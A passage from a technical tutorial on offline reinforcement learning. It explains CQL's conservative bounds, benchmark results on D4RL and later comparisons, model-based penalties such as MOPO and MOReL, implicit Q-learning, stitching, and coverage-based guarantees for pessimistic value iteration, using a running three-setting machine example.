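$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(e(s_t)-\alpha\,d(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $s_0 = s$, the later $s_t$ are the states that the policy passes through, and

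$$d(s)=\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid s)^2}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1, \qquad e(s)=\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The quantity $d$ measures how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour, and $\alpha d$ is the penalty. The allowance for sampling error is $e$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n(s)$ is the number of records of state $s$, and $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on how much outcomes vary. The penalty is never negative and is zero only where the policy matches the logged behaviour. $\hat V^\pi$ is a lower bound if $\alpha$ is large enough for the penalty to exceed the sampling error. The closer the policy is to the logged behaviour, the larger $\alpha$ has to be. Kumar and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the log contains every action in every state it covers.

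This second bound applies only to the policy's average value, so individual Q-values can still be too high. For example, medium's 0.65 in the table exceeds its true average of 0.6. The size of $\alpha$ matters for the high setting, whose single record of 0.9 exceeds the true average of −1.28 by 2.18. The penalty subtracts $99\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.022 to produce a lower bound. An operator with only the log could not calculate this minimum because the true average is unknown. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the estimate would be −0.09, which is far too optimistic, although the agent would still choose medium.

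Even a valid lower bound on an action's average reward doesn't limit its worst outcome. Suppose a fourth setting gives a reward of 1 in 999 uses out of 1,000 and −100 in the other, when it injures someone. Its average reward is 0.899, so an estimate of 0.85 would be a correct lower bound. An agent could rightly prefer this setting to medium, but the setting would still injure someone about once in every thousand uses. To avoid that, the designers would have to give injuries a much larger negative reward or limit them separately.

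Kumar and colleagues checked the bound on three logs from the simulated hopping robot by comparing each algorithm's predicted value with the return its policy earned. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 points, and the simpler version's were too low by 23 to 157. Two other methods overestimated the return on all three logs. BEAR, which constrains the policy instead, was too high by up to about 1,400 points. Taking the lowest of several Q-networks, a common safeguard, gave errors from about 2,500 points to 26 trillion.

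Another experiment compared the Q-values of logged actions with the highest Q-value among randomly chosen ones. With BEAR on expert data, the best random action had a higher Q-value than the expert's, and the difference grew during training until the policy got worse. With CQL, the logged actions generally kept the higher values. The proofs cover tables and linear functions but only some neural networks, so these tests support the theory where it is weakest.

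### Two to five times the return

The abstract of the CQL paper states that its policies often earned 2 to 5 times the return of earlier methods. Most of the evidence comes from D4RL. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, combined fixed logs, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers can run the finished policies. They would have preferred real systems, but trials on those are hard to standardize, and they judged off-policy evaluation too unreliable to replace them. To make tasks comparable, they convert each return into a score:

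$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

For the simple walking and running robots, a "medium" log comes from one partly trained policy, a "mixed" log holds everything an agent experienced while training to that level, and a "medium-expert" log combines expert and mediocre behaviour. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot must piece together a route from parts of other journeys. The robotic hand tasks have only 25 human demonstrations each. Other tasks involve a kitchen, road traffic and a driving simulator.

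The table compares the main version of CQL with the best of the other methods in the CQL paper. BRAC is another method that penalizes departures from the logged behaviour.

| Log | CQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 44.4 | 45.5 (BRAC) |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 47.6 (BEAR) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.0 | 111.9 (behaviour cloning) |
| Walker, mixed | 26.7 | 11.3 (behaviour cloning) |
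| Walker, random and expert | 91.1 | 2.7 (BRAC) |
| Ant in medium maze, varied goals | 53.7 | 8.0 (BEAR) |
| Robotic hand, hammer, human data | 4.4 | 1.5 (behaviour cloning) |
| Robotic hand, pen, cloned data | 39.2 | 56.9 (behaviour cloning) |

CQL's large advantages came on logs that mix good and bad behaviour or require the agent to combine parts of the recorded behaviour. On logs from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier method. Some of the advantages were also large only in relative terms. On the nail-hammering task, CQL scored three times as high as the next best method but less than 5% of the expert level.

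At least one of CQL's apparent gains is probably much too large. The CQL paper lists the same five scores for the other methods on two different walker logs, mixed and medium-expert, which looks like a copying error. It gives BRAC 0.9 on the medium-expert log, but *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which took its comparison scores from the same D4RL paper, gives BRAC 66.6. CQL's score of 98.7 is about one and a half times that.

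CQL also did well when data were scarce. With 1% of the Atari records that Agarwal and colleagues had used, it scored 14,012 on the game Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two unconstrained methods. With 10% of the records, its lead on Q*bert was much smaller, and it was slightly behind on two of the five games tested.

D4RL measures skill better than safety. In medicine and finance, the same action can often have different results, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does not explore such environments in depth. A hidden risk like the machine's breakdown is therefore largely untested. The score is an average return, so a robot that falls only loses reward. Developers can also tune their methods by running policies in the simulator. Fu and colleagues warn that this leads to overly optimistic expectations, and they set aside separate tasks for tuning.

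### CQL in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

D4RL remains in use, and *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of reinforcement learning data that includes 31 D4RL datasets. CQL is still a standard baseline on D4RL, but it no longer leads. *UNIQ* (2026) compares methods on nine of the walking and running datasets. CQL averages 78, slightly above TD3+BC at 76 and below implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from logged actions, at 82. ReBRAC, a refined relative of TD3+BC, averages 90, and EDAC, which uses a group of deliberately varied Q-networks, averages 93. UNIQ itself, which adapts its degree of caution to the data, averages 85, which contradicts the paper's claim that it surpasses ReBRAC.

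The ranking depends on which scores a table uses. *UNIQ* copied the scores of all the older methods from a 2023 collection. In *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CQL averages 78 on eight similar logs and ReBRAC averages 76, mainly because ReBRAC's scores on some of them are far lower than in *UNIQ*. Five of the eight CQL scores are identical to those in the 2020 paper, so the 2025 paper probably copied them too. Both tables are weak evidence of how CQL would perform if retrained today.

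*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) itself trained offline methods, including CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, for agents that must adapt to related tasks. It used default settings throughout. CQL generally matched IQL and clearly beat it in two environments, while TD3+BC usually did worse. The paper still found IQL more robust overall.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result from training CQL, BCQ and TD3+BC five times each to control the flow of work in a warehouse. Off-policy evaluation put CQL's long-term value 23% above the existing policy's, compared with about 10% for the other two, so an operator choosing by this estimate alone would have picked CQL. But CQL was the least consistent method, with an immediate reward that was 114% lower on average and ranged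 from a gain of 17% to a loss of 226% across the five runs. BCQ stayed within about 4% of the existing policy in every run. A policy can sensibly accept lower rewards now for higher ones later, but such a wide spread means that the result depends heavily on the random starting point of training.

### Too much caution

Like BCQ's threshold, CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on the number of records. If the machine's log had a million records in the same proportions, and all 10,000 uses of high had earned 0.9, CQL with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and $\mu$ on high would still value high at −4.05 and choose medium. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, it would value high at about 0.80 and choose it. The agent switches to high when $\alpha$ falls below 0.003. With the original log of 100 records, an $\alpha$ that low would have led the agent to the dangerous setting, so no fixed $\alpha$ is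 right for both logs.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in logs where good behaviour is rare. They mixed random and expert records for two simulated robots and raised the random share from 50% to 90%, keeping the total at a million steps. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose, even though the log with 90% random data still had 100,000 expert steps. They argue that methods like CQL treat rare but valuable records much like untried actions.

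Their remedy has two parts. In the first, a clustering algorithm groups similar records, and training gives more weight to the small groups. Because this also makes training rely more on scarce data, they add a penalty for uncertain actions outside the log. The second part is a looser penalty in CQL itself. They use $d(s)$, the quantity in Theorem 3.2, to measure how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour in each state, and choose a tolerance $\Delta$. Only the departure beyond $\Delta$ lowers the policy's value. On the machine, a policy that always chooses medium has a departure of 1, and one that always chooses high has a departure of 99. With $\Delta$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.05, the first policy keeps its full value of 0.6, while the second is still worth −4.0.

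Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on most of their tasks. However, the looser penalty does nothing to offset sampling error within the tolerance, so no value of $\alpha$ can satisfy the condition for a lower bound there unless the log's averages happen to be exact. If the designers set $\Delta$ at 99 on the original log, high would return to its misleading value of 0.9. Less caution is useful when the rare actions in a log are good, but one lucky record is not enough to determine whether they are. Where mistakes could do serious harm, it therefore makes more sense to relax the penalty as evidence accumulates than in response to a disappointing policy score.

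### Unfamiliar states and learned simulators

CQL corrects the values of unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Kumar and colleagues note that training never uses Q-values in states outside the log, but that the finished policy may reach such states in use. Neither theorem covers these states, since both concern logged states. For example, a warehouse controller might have accurate values for every normal workload and still choose badly during a shutdown of a kind missing from the log.

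Model-based methods try to deal with unfamiliar states as well. They first use the log to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any state and action. The policy then practises in this learned simulator. The danger is that it will find and exploit places where the simulator is wrong. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), which Yu and colleagues introduced, reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

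$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates the model's error, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 1, high with a predicted reward of 0.9 and an estimated error of 1 would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and medium with a predicted reward of 0.6 and an estimated error of 0.05 would be worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55.

Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the penalized simulator is a lower bound on its real return, provided that $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error. The best policy in this simulator has a real return at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below that of any other policy $\pi$, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty under $\pi$. Since the model is usually accurate for states and actions like those in the dataset, the best policy in the simulator should do about as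 well as the behaviour policy or better.

The proof can require a very large penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the most general version of the bound sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an estimated model error of 0.01 would lower the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand. They train several neural networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes, and use the widest range as $u$. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. A network that has seen a single good result from the high setting could fit it closely and predict a narrow range, which would make the penalty small despite the danger.

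*MOReL* (2020) introduced a stricter method at about the same time. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and an unknown pair ends the episode in the simulator. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the practical version, which trains several models. If any two predict next states further apart than a threshold, the agent moves to a state called HALT and receives a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder form, in which the episode ends and all later rewards count as zero.

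MOPO's softer penalty lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage. This is reasonable for a simulated robot, but on a physical one, a large enough expected reward could outweigh the penalty for a step that breaks it. MOReL's rule would discourage that step much more strongly if the models' predictions disagreed. Both rules apply only during training, so the finished policy does not stop when it reaches an unknown state unless the developers add a separate safeguard.

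MOPO's results show both the benefit and the risk of going beyond the logged data. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO's average return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode and 1,070 for the best method without a model. In a second test, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO was only about 9% better than the best logged episode. On the D4RL log that combined expert and mediocre hopping, it scored 24, compared with 112 for behaviour cloning and 56 for a similar model-based method with no penalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO has trouble when a log contains little variety, as records of competent routine work often do.

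More recent work has applied the idea to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to a different training algorithm so that controllers can go cautiously beyond the logged behaviour. The method still depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Yu and colleagues warned that without reliable estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. They also said that offline learning needed much more work before it was used where safety is critical.

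## Learning only from logged actions: implicit Q-learning and imitation

BCQ and CQL both estimate Q-values for actions that may be missing from the log, then try to limit the harm from bad estimates. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL avoids those estimates by using only the Q-values of state-action pairs that appear in the log, but it can still learn a better policy than the one that produced the data.

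### How implicit Q-learning works

The maximum in the Bellman update is taken over all actions, including unfamiliar ones that aren't in the log. IQL replaces it with a separate estimate, $V(s)$, of a state's value if the agent takes one of the better logged actions there. Training has three steps.

1. Estimate state values. A network fits $V(s)$ to the Q-values of the logged actions by minimizing

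$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the Q-value is below $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise. A squared error therefore has weight $\tau$ if the Q-value is above $V(s)$, and $1-\tau$ if it is below. Statisticians call the $V(s)$ that minimizes this weighted error an expectile. When $\tau$ is 0.5, it is the average of the Q-values, and a higher $\tau$ moves it towards the Q-value of the best logged action.

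2. Update the Q-values. The Bellman target uses $V(s')$ in place of the maximum:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

3. Train the policy by weighted imitation. The policy copies logged actions, with more weight on those that are better than the state's value:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\log \pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

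With $\beta$ at 0, this is plain behaviour cloning. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy favour the best logged actions more strongly.

To see what $\tau$ does, suppose a state has two equally frequent logged actions, worth 0 and 1. The loss is smallest where the two weighted errors balance, so $\tau(1-V) = (1-\tau)V$, which gives $V = \tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.9, then $V$ is 0.9, close to the value of the better action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best policy that uses only logged actions. A very high $\tau$ makes training harder, so they used 0.9 for maze tasks and 0.7 for walking and running.

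### Good actions and lucky results

IQL's Q-value update uses the ordinary squared error, which averages the good and bad results of each action, and the expectile for $V$ is then taken over only those averages. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected the simpler design of dropping $V$ and applying the asymmetric loss directly to the Q-values, because a high target can come from a lucky result as well as from a good action. For example, the high setting of the three-setting machine earns 0.9 four times in five and −10 otherwise, an average of −1.28. Even with plentiful records of both outcomes, the simpler design with $\tau$ at 0.9 would value this setting at about 0.61, slightly above the medium setting's 0.6.

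Experiments with random outcomes give this argument partial support. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 85 simulated datasets for agents that must reach a given goal. Some of its mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three places at random, one of which is a dead end. HIQL, a relative of IQL that learns state values but no Q-values, guided a four-legged robot to its goal 91% of the time in an ordinary maze and 42% of the time in a teleporter maze of the same size. The success rate of a method that estimates the value of the logged behaviour fell less, from 83% to 53%. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to optimism about lucky outcomes. However, a simpler method without Q-values succeeded more often in the teleporter maze (39%) than in the ordinary one (16%).

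### A rare action is still a logged action

Averaging helps only if the log has enough results, and the original log has only one for the high setting. With $\tau$ at 0.9, the machine's state value is about 0.596. The table shows how often IQL's policy would choose each setting.

| Setting | Share of the log | Average logged reward | Share of choices, $\beta$ = 3 | Share of choices, $\beta$ = 10 |
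|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.6 | 56% | 57% |
| High | 1% | 0.9 | 2.8% | 23% |

With $\beta$ at 3, the policy picks the dangerous setting almost three times as often as the operator did. The machine breaks down about once in 180 uses instead of once in 500, and the true average reward falls from 0.53 to 0.51. With $\beta$ at 10, which Kostrikov and colleagues used in the mazes, the machine breaks down about once in 22 uses and the average reward falls to 0.15. Avoiding unseen actions in training does not protect against rare logged ones. A developer could make the finished policy always take its most likely setting, which is medium for both values of $\beta$, but this would also discard a rare setting that was better.

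More data would correct the mistake. If the log held a million records in the same proportions, with the usual share of breakdowns, the Q-value of high would be about −1.28. With $\beta$ at 3, the policy would choose high about once in 24,000 uses.

The expectile also limits how much a lucky record affects earlier decisions. The step that leads to the machine has a true value of 0.54, which ordinary Q-learning overestimated at 0.81. IQL's estimate is 0.9 × 0.596, or about 0.54, but it depends on $\tau$ and rises to 0.65 at $\tau = 0.99$.

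Other settings matter as well. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed one part of IQL at a time on simulated walking and running tasks. Five of the changes each cut the total score by 14% to 17%, including raising $\tau$ and training the policy after the values instead of alongside them. The original IQL paper treats those two training orders as interchangeable.

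### How copying goes wrong

Because IQL's policy comes from imitation, it can fail in the same way as behaviour cloning. The developers of ALVINN, a neural network that learned in the 1980s to drive a van from human demonstrations, noticed the problem early. Human drivers rarely stray from the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back onto it.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar states, and a task lasts 100 steps. If mistakes did not compound, the policy would make $H\varepsilon = 1$ per task on average. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of a mistake by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, which sums to about 37 wrong actions on average over the 100 steps. The quadratic bound from 2011, $H^2\varepsilon$, is 100, the same as the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing here. Lowering the bound to one mistake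 would require an error rate of one in 10,000.

Some imitation methods try to improve on the logged behavior by taking a desired total reward as an input. Decision Transformer (2021) is the best-known example. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each logged action from the preceding states and actions and the total reward that followed. In use, the operator sets a high target for this total, and the model produces the actions that would normally go with it. The method doesn't use Q-values, so extrapolation error in them can't affect it.

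However, this approach does not distinguish returns earned by luck from returns that an action reliably produces. Suppose the low setting always earns exactly 0.5 and the medium setting exactly 0.6. Given a target of 0.9, a model that fits the machine's log perfectly will choose the high setting every time, because only that setting has ever earned 0.9. A larger log does not help. Among 10,000 uses of high, about 8,000 would have earned 0.9, and the breakdowns would be recorded with a different return, so they would not affect the model's choice at a target of 0.9. A target of 0.6 would produce the right choice, but the operator would have to know in advance which returns a policy can reliably achieve.

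### Can a policy beat the log without leaving it?

The usual argument is that a policy can outperform the logged behaviour without exploration risk, because it can act differently from what people normally did without doing anything they never did. It can take the best of several familiar actions every time, as when the machine's operator switches entirely to medium. It can also join parts of different records, which researchers call stitching. If one logged journey goes from A to B and another from B to C, an agent can travel from A to C using only logged actions.

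The Bellman update makes stitching possible because the value of reaching C raises the value of B, which in turn raises the value of the steps that lead from A to B. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this in a small U-shaped maze whose log held one optimal journey and 99 random ones. They compared IQL with a one-step method, which estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on it only once. The one-step method's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal because the logged behaviour was mostly random, and its policy was poor. IQL's values were close to the true optimum.

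Their larger test used D4RL. The table shows one total score for nine logs of walking and running and another for six logs from Ant Maze, a set of maze tasks with a four-legged robot. An expert would score about 900 on the first group and 600 on the second.

| Method | Walking and running | Ant Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 467 | 100 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 666 | 134 |
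| Decision Transformer | 673 | 112 |
| One-step method | 685 | 125 |
| TD3+BC | 677 | 164 |
| CQL | 699 | 304 |
| IQL | 692 | 378 |

Copying the best tenth of the episodes did almost as well as any other method on the walking and running tasks, where the logs contain many nearly optimal episodes. The logs for the medium and large mazes contain few or no such episodes. Behaviour cloning and Decision Transformer scored 0 on all four of those logs, while IQL scored between 40 and 71.

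Kostrikov and colleagues took this as evidence of stitching, but *OGBench* states that the original Ant Maze tasks do not test it, and provides mazes that do. One type of log contains long journeys and another contains only short ones, of at most four squares, so the agent may have to join up to eight of them. In the large maze, a version of IQL that accepts different goals reached them 34% of the time with the long journeys and 7% with the short ones. Behaviour cloning fell from 24% to 3%. HIQL, which first picks an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it, fell from 91% to 67%. In the largest maze, HIQL scored 2% with the short journeys and every other method scored 0. Learning from logged actions can produce new routes, but the standard form of IQL is much worse at this than its D4RL scores suggest.

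Researchers also disagree about which methods can stitch. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that imitation-based methods should not be expected to stitch, even with unlimited data and very large networks. These methods train on pairs of states and goals that occur together in the log, and stitching requires pairs that do not. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested the related claim that stitching needs the Bellman update. In their experiments, where agents moved boxes around a grid, agents that learned values directly from complete returns could also stitch, and network size mattered more than the type of update. These agents learned online, so the result may not carry over to a fixed log.

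The box experiments also show a weakness in the safety argument for stitching. In one test, agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. An agent could use only familiar actions and still create an arrangement that had never occurred in training, by leaving one box in the quarter in between while it carried another to the goal. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes grew.

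Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that two journeys by a real robot hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, so stitching depends on treating similar states as equivalent. This is usually harmless in a maze, but two hospital patients with similar test results may need different treatment. A policy that joins the first half of one patient's record to the second half of another's would be testing an untried combination.

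### From values to actions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that other parts of offline learning often matter more than the Q-values, which most research has tried to improve. They trained values and policies separately on different amounts of data, in more than 15,000 runs, and compared ways of turning the same values into a policy.

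In this comparison, an alternative that works like TD3+BC matched or beat IQL's weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walking robot with logs from exploratory agents, the alternative scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99, although both used the same IQL values. One reason is that a few records with very high weights can dominate the imitation, so the policy overfits to them. The machine's single lucky record has this effect when $\beta$ is large.

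Park and colleagues advise against using weighted imitation at all, for performance reasons, but following their advice can make the policy less safe. Weighted imitation keeps the policy's actions within the range of the logged ones, while the alternative can follow rising Q-values somewhat beyond that range, where the estimates are least reliable. Actions within the range can still be dangerous. If some drivers in a log swerved left around an obstacle and others swerved right, the average of the two is to drive straight into it. IQL's original policy is a single bell curve over actions, so it could be centred on that average.

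In the same study, Park and colleagues trained IQL policies offline on six tasks, let them continue to learn online, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the extra training improved the policies on the states they visited themselves but not on states like those in the log. This suggests that offline methods already choose well in familiar states and that much of the remaining error comes from states the log does not cover, where IQL's restriction to logged actions offers no protection.

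Park and colleagues recommend logs that cover more states, even if the actions in them are worse. In their tests, logs from experts with more random noise in their actions often produced better policies than less noisy logs did. Noise takes the expert slightly off course, so the log includes examples of recovery, which ALVINN's human drivers rarely provided. But on real equipment, collecting such a log would bring back some of the exploration risk. They also propose adjusting each action while the policy is in use, in the direction that raises the action's estimated Q-value. This improved performance in many simulated tasks, but it relies on Q-values in the states where those values have been tested least.

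### Long tasks and very large logs

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger log would solve many of these problems. They used up to a billion steps per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks included guiding a humanoid robot through a giant maze and rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm. The researchers removed goals that required going beyond the data, and checked that similar logs were good enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects. Gaps in the log were therefore unlikely to explain a failure.

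None of the four standard methods, including IQL and a form of behaviour cloning, solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. A network with 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest one.

Park and colleagues propose that the main cause is the length of the tasks, because errors in the Bellman targets accumulate over the steps between an action and its reward. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which one wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning passes the value of the goal back one state at a time. A version that adds up 64 logged rewards before using an estimate needs only about 64 updates to cover 4,096 states, and its performance declined more slowly as the lock got longer. On the robot tasks,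 similar changes let the methods make much better use of large logs. Their method SHARSA, which reduces the number of steps for both the values and the policy, generally performed best.

Newer algorithms combine this idea with IQL. In *From Suboptimal to Optimal*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) group actions into chunks, so that the policy makes fewer decisions, and evaluate the chunks using IQL's expectile loss. They report an average of 91 on D4RL's nine walking and running logs, compared with 77 for the original IQL. But copying the best episodes already does well on these logs, so the result is little evidence of performance on long tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) instead uses OGBench, whose standard set for offline learning has 50 tasks in movement and object handling.

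## What pessimism guarantees, and the coverage it needs

Researchers get benchmark scores by running the finished policy, but a hospital wants to know how good a policy is before running it. A theorem offers a different kind of evidence. If its assumptions hold, it limits how far a learned policy can fall short before anyone has tried it. The shortfall of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the difference

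$$\text{shortfall}(\hat\pi) = V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ is the average return that policy $\pi$ earns from the starting state $s_1$. The size of the guarantee depends mainly on coverage, the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

### Measuring coverage

Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that a record in the log shows the same state and action. The concentrability of the policy is the largest ratio between the two:

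$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

A value of 1 means the log matches the policy exactly. In the log from the three-setting machine, half the records show the medium setting, so a policy that always chooses medium has a concentrability of 1/0.5 = 2. A policy that always chooses high has a concentrability of 1/0.01 = 100.

All-policy concentrability is the largest value of $C^{\pi}$ over all policies, $\max_\pi C^{\pi}$, which is 100 for the machine. It is small only if the log covers everything any policy might do. Single-policy concentrability is the value for one policy, usually the best one, and is written $C^*$. It is 2 for the machine, because medium is the best setting.

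The difference grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward, at the very end. An agent that chooses at random finds this sequence on average once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 episodes, so the good policy's concentrability at the last step is also 1,048,576. A log of a million random episodes has a 61% chance of containing the sequence.

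Now suppose the log came from a skilled demonstrator who made each choice correctly 95% of the time. About 36% of the episodes contain the whole correct sequence, so the good policy's concentrability falls to 2.8. The all-policy figure rises to about $10^{26}$, since the demonstrator almost never makes 20 wrong choices in a row. However the log is collected, the all-policy figure can't fall below 1,048,576, because there are that many sequences and at least one must appear in no more than 1 in 1,048,576 episodes. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the board game Go as a realistic case. Almost every position is reachable under some policy, so covering all policies takes an impractical amount of data.

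All-policy coverage also requires someone to have tried everything, including disastrous actions, whereas records of competent work can be enough to cover one good policy.

Coverage also depends on how the choices are connected. If each correct choice in the 20-step task earned its own reward and had no effect on later steps, 100 random episodes would be plenty to work out the right sequence, because they would contain about 50 records of each action at every step.

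### Where the shortfall comes from

Older guarantees for offline learning mostly assumed all-policy coverage. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved one that depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. They consider tasks of $H$ steps without discounting, and define the estimation error at step $h$ as

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

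The first part is what the action is really worth if the estimated values $\hat V_{h+1}$ of the next states are taken as given, and $\hat Q_h$ is the algorithm's estimate. The error is negative when the algorithm overrates an action. Jin and colleagues show that the shortfall is always the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

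Here $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}$ averages over the states and actions that the learned policy visits, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}$ does the same for the best policy, and $\hat Q_h(s,\pi)$ is the estimated value of following $\pi$'s choice in state $s$.

In the machine example, ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of high at 0.9 when its true average is −1.28, so it chooses high and falls short of medium by 0.6 + 1.28 = 1.88. The error for high is −1.28 − 0.9 = −2.18, so spurious correlation contributes 2.18. Intrinsic uncertainty is zero because the logged average for medium happens to be correct. The optimization error is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. This term is never positive when the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't add to the shortfall here.

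Spurious correlation arises because the algorithm uses the same log to estimate the values and to choose among them. Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0 on average, and the log has one record of each, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average because of the noise.

Longer tasks have more points at which luck can mislead the learner. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined society in which good deeds make a good outcome more likely but not certain. In a small sample, some people behave badly and still end up well. A robot trained on these records without considering uncertainty could easily infer that bad behaviour leads to good outcomes.

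### Subtracting the uncertainty

Jin and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimistic value iteration, which starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every action from the log, as the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that is larger where the log has less data.
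3. Limit the result to the range of returns that are possible from that step on.
4. Choose the action with the highest remaining value in each state, and pass that value back to the step before.

The penalty has to be large enough. With high probability, say 95%, it must be at least as large as the error in the first calculation for every state and action at once. If it is, the algorithm never overrates an action, so the spurious correlation term can't be positive. It may still underrate actions, by at most twice the penalty, which leaves

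$$\text{shortfall}(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The bound adds up the penalties only along the best policy's path. Poorly recorded actions elsewhere, however many, do not weaken it, even though the algorithm is not given that path in advance.

A choice between two actions with rewards between 0 and 1 shows how the penalty works. By Hoeffding's inequality, an action's true average reward lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2n)}$ of its average over $n$ records at least 95% of the time.

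| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average logged reward | 0.7 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Lower limit | 0.66 | −0.36 |

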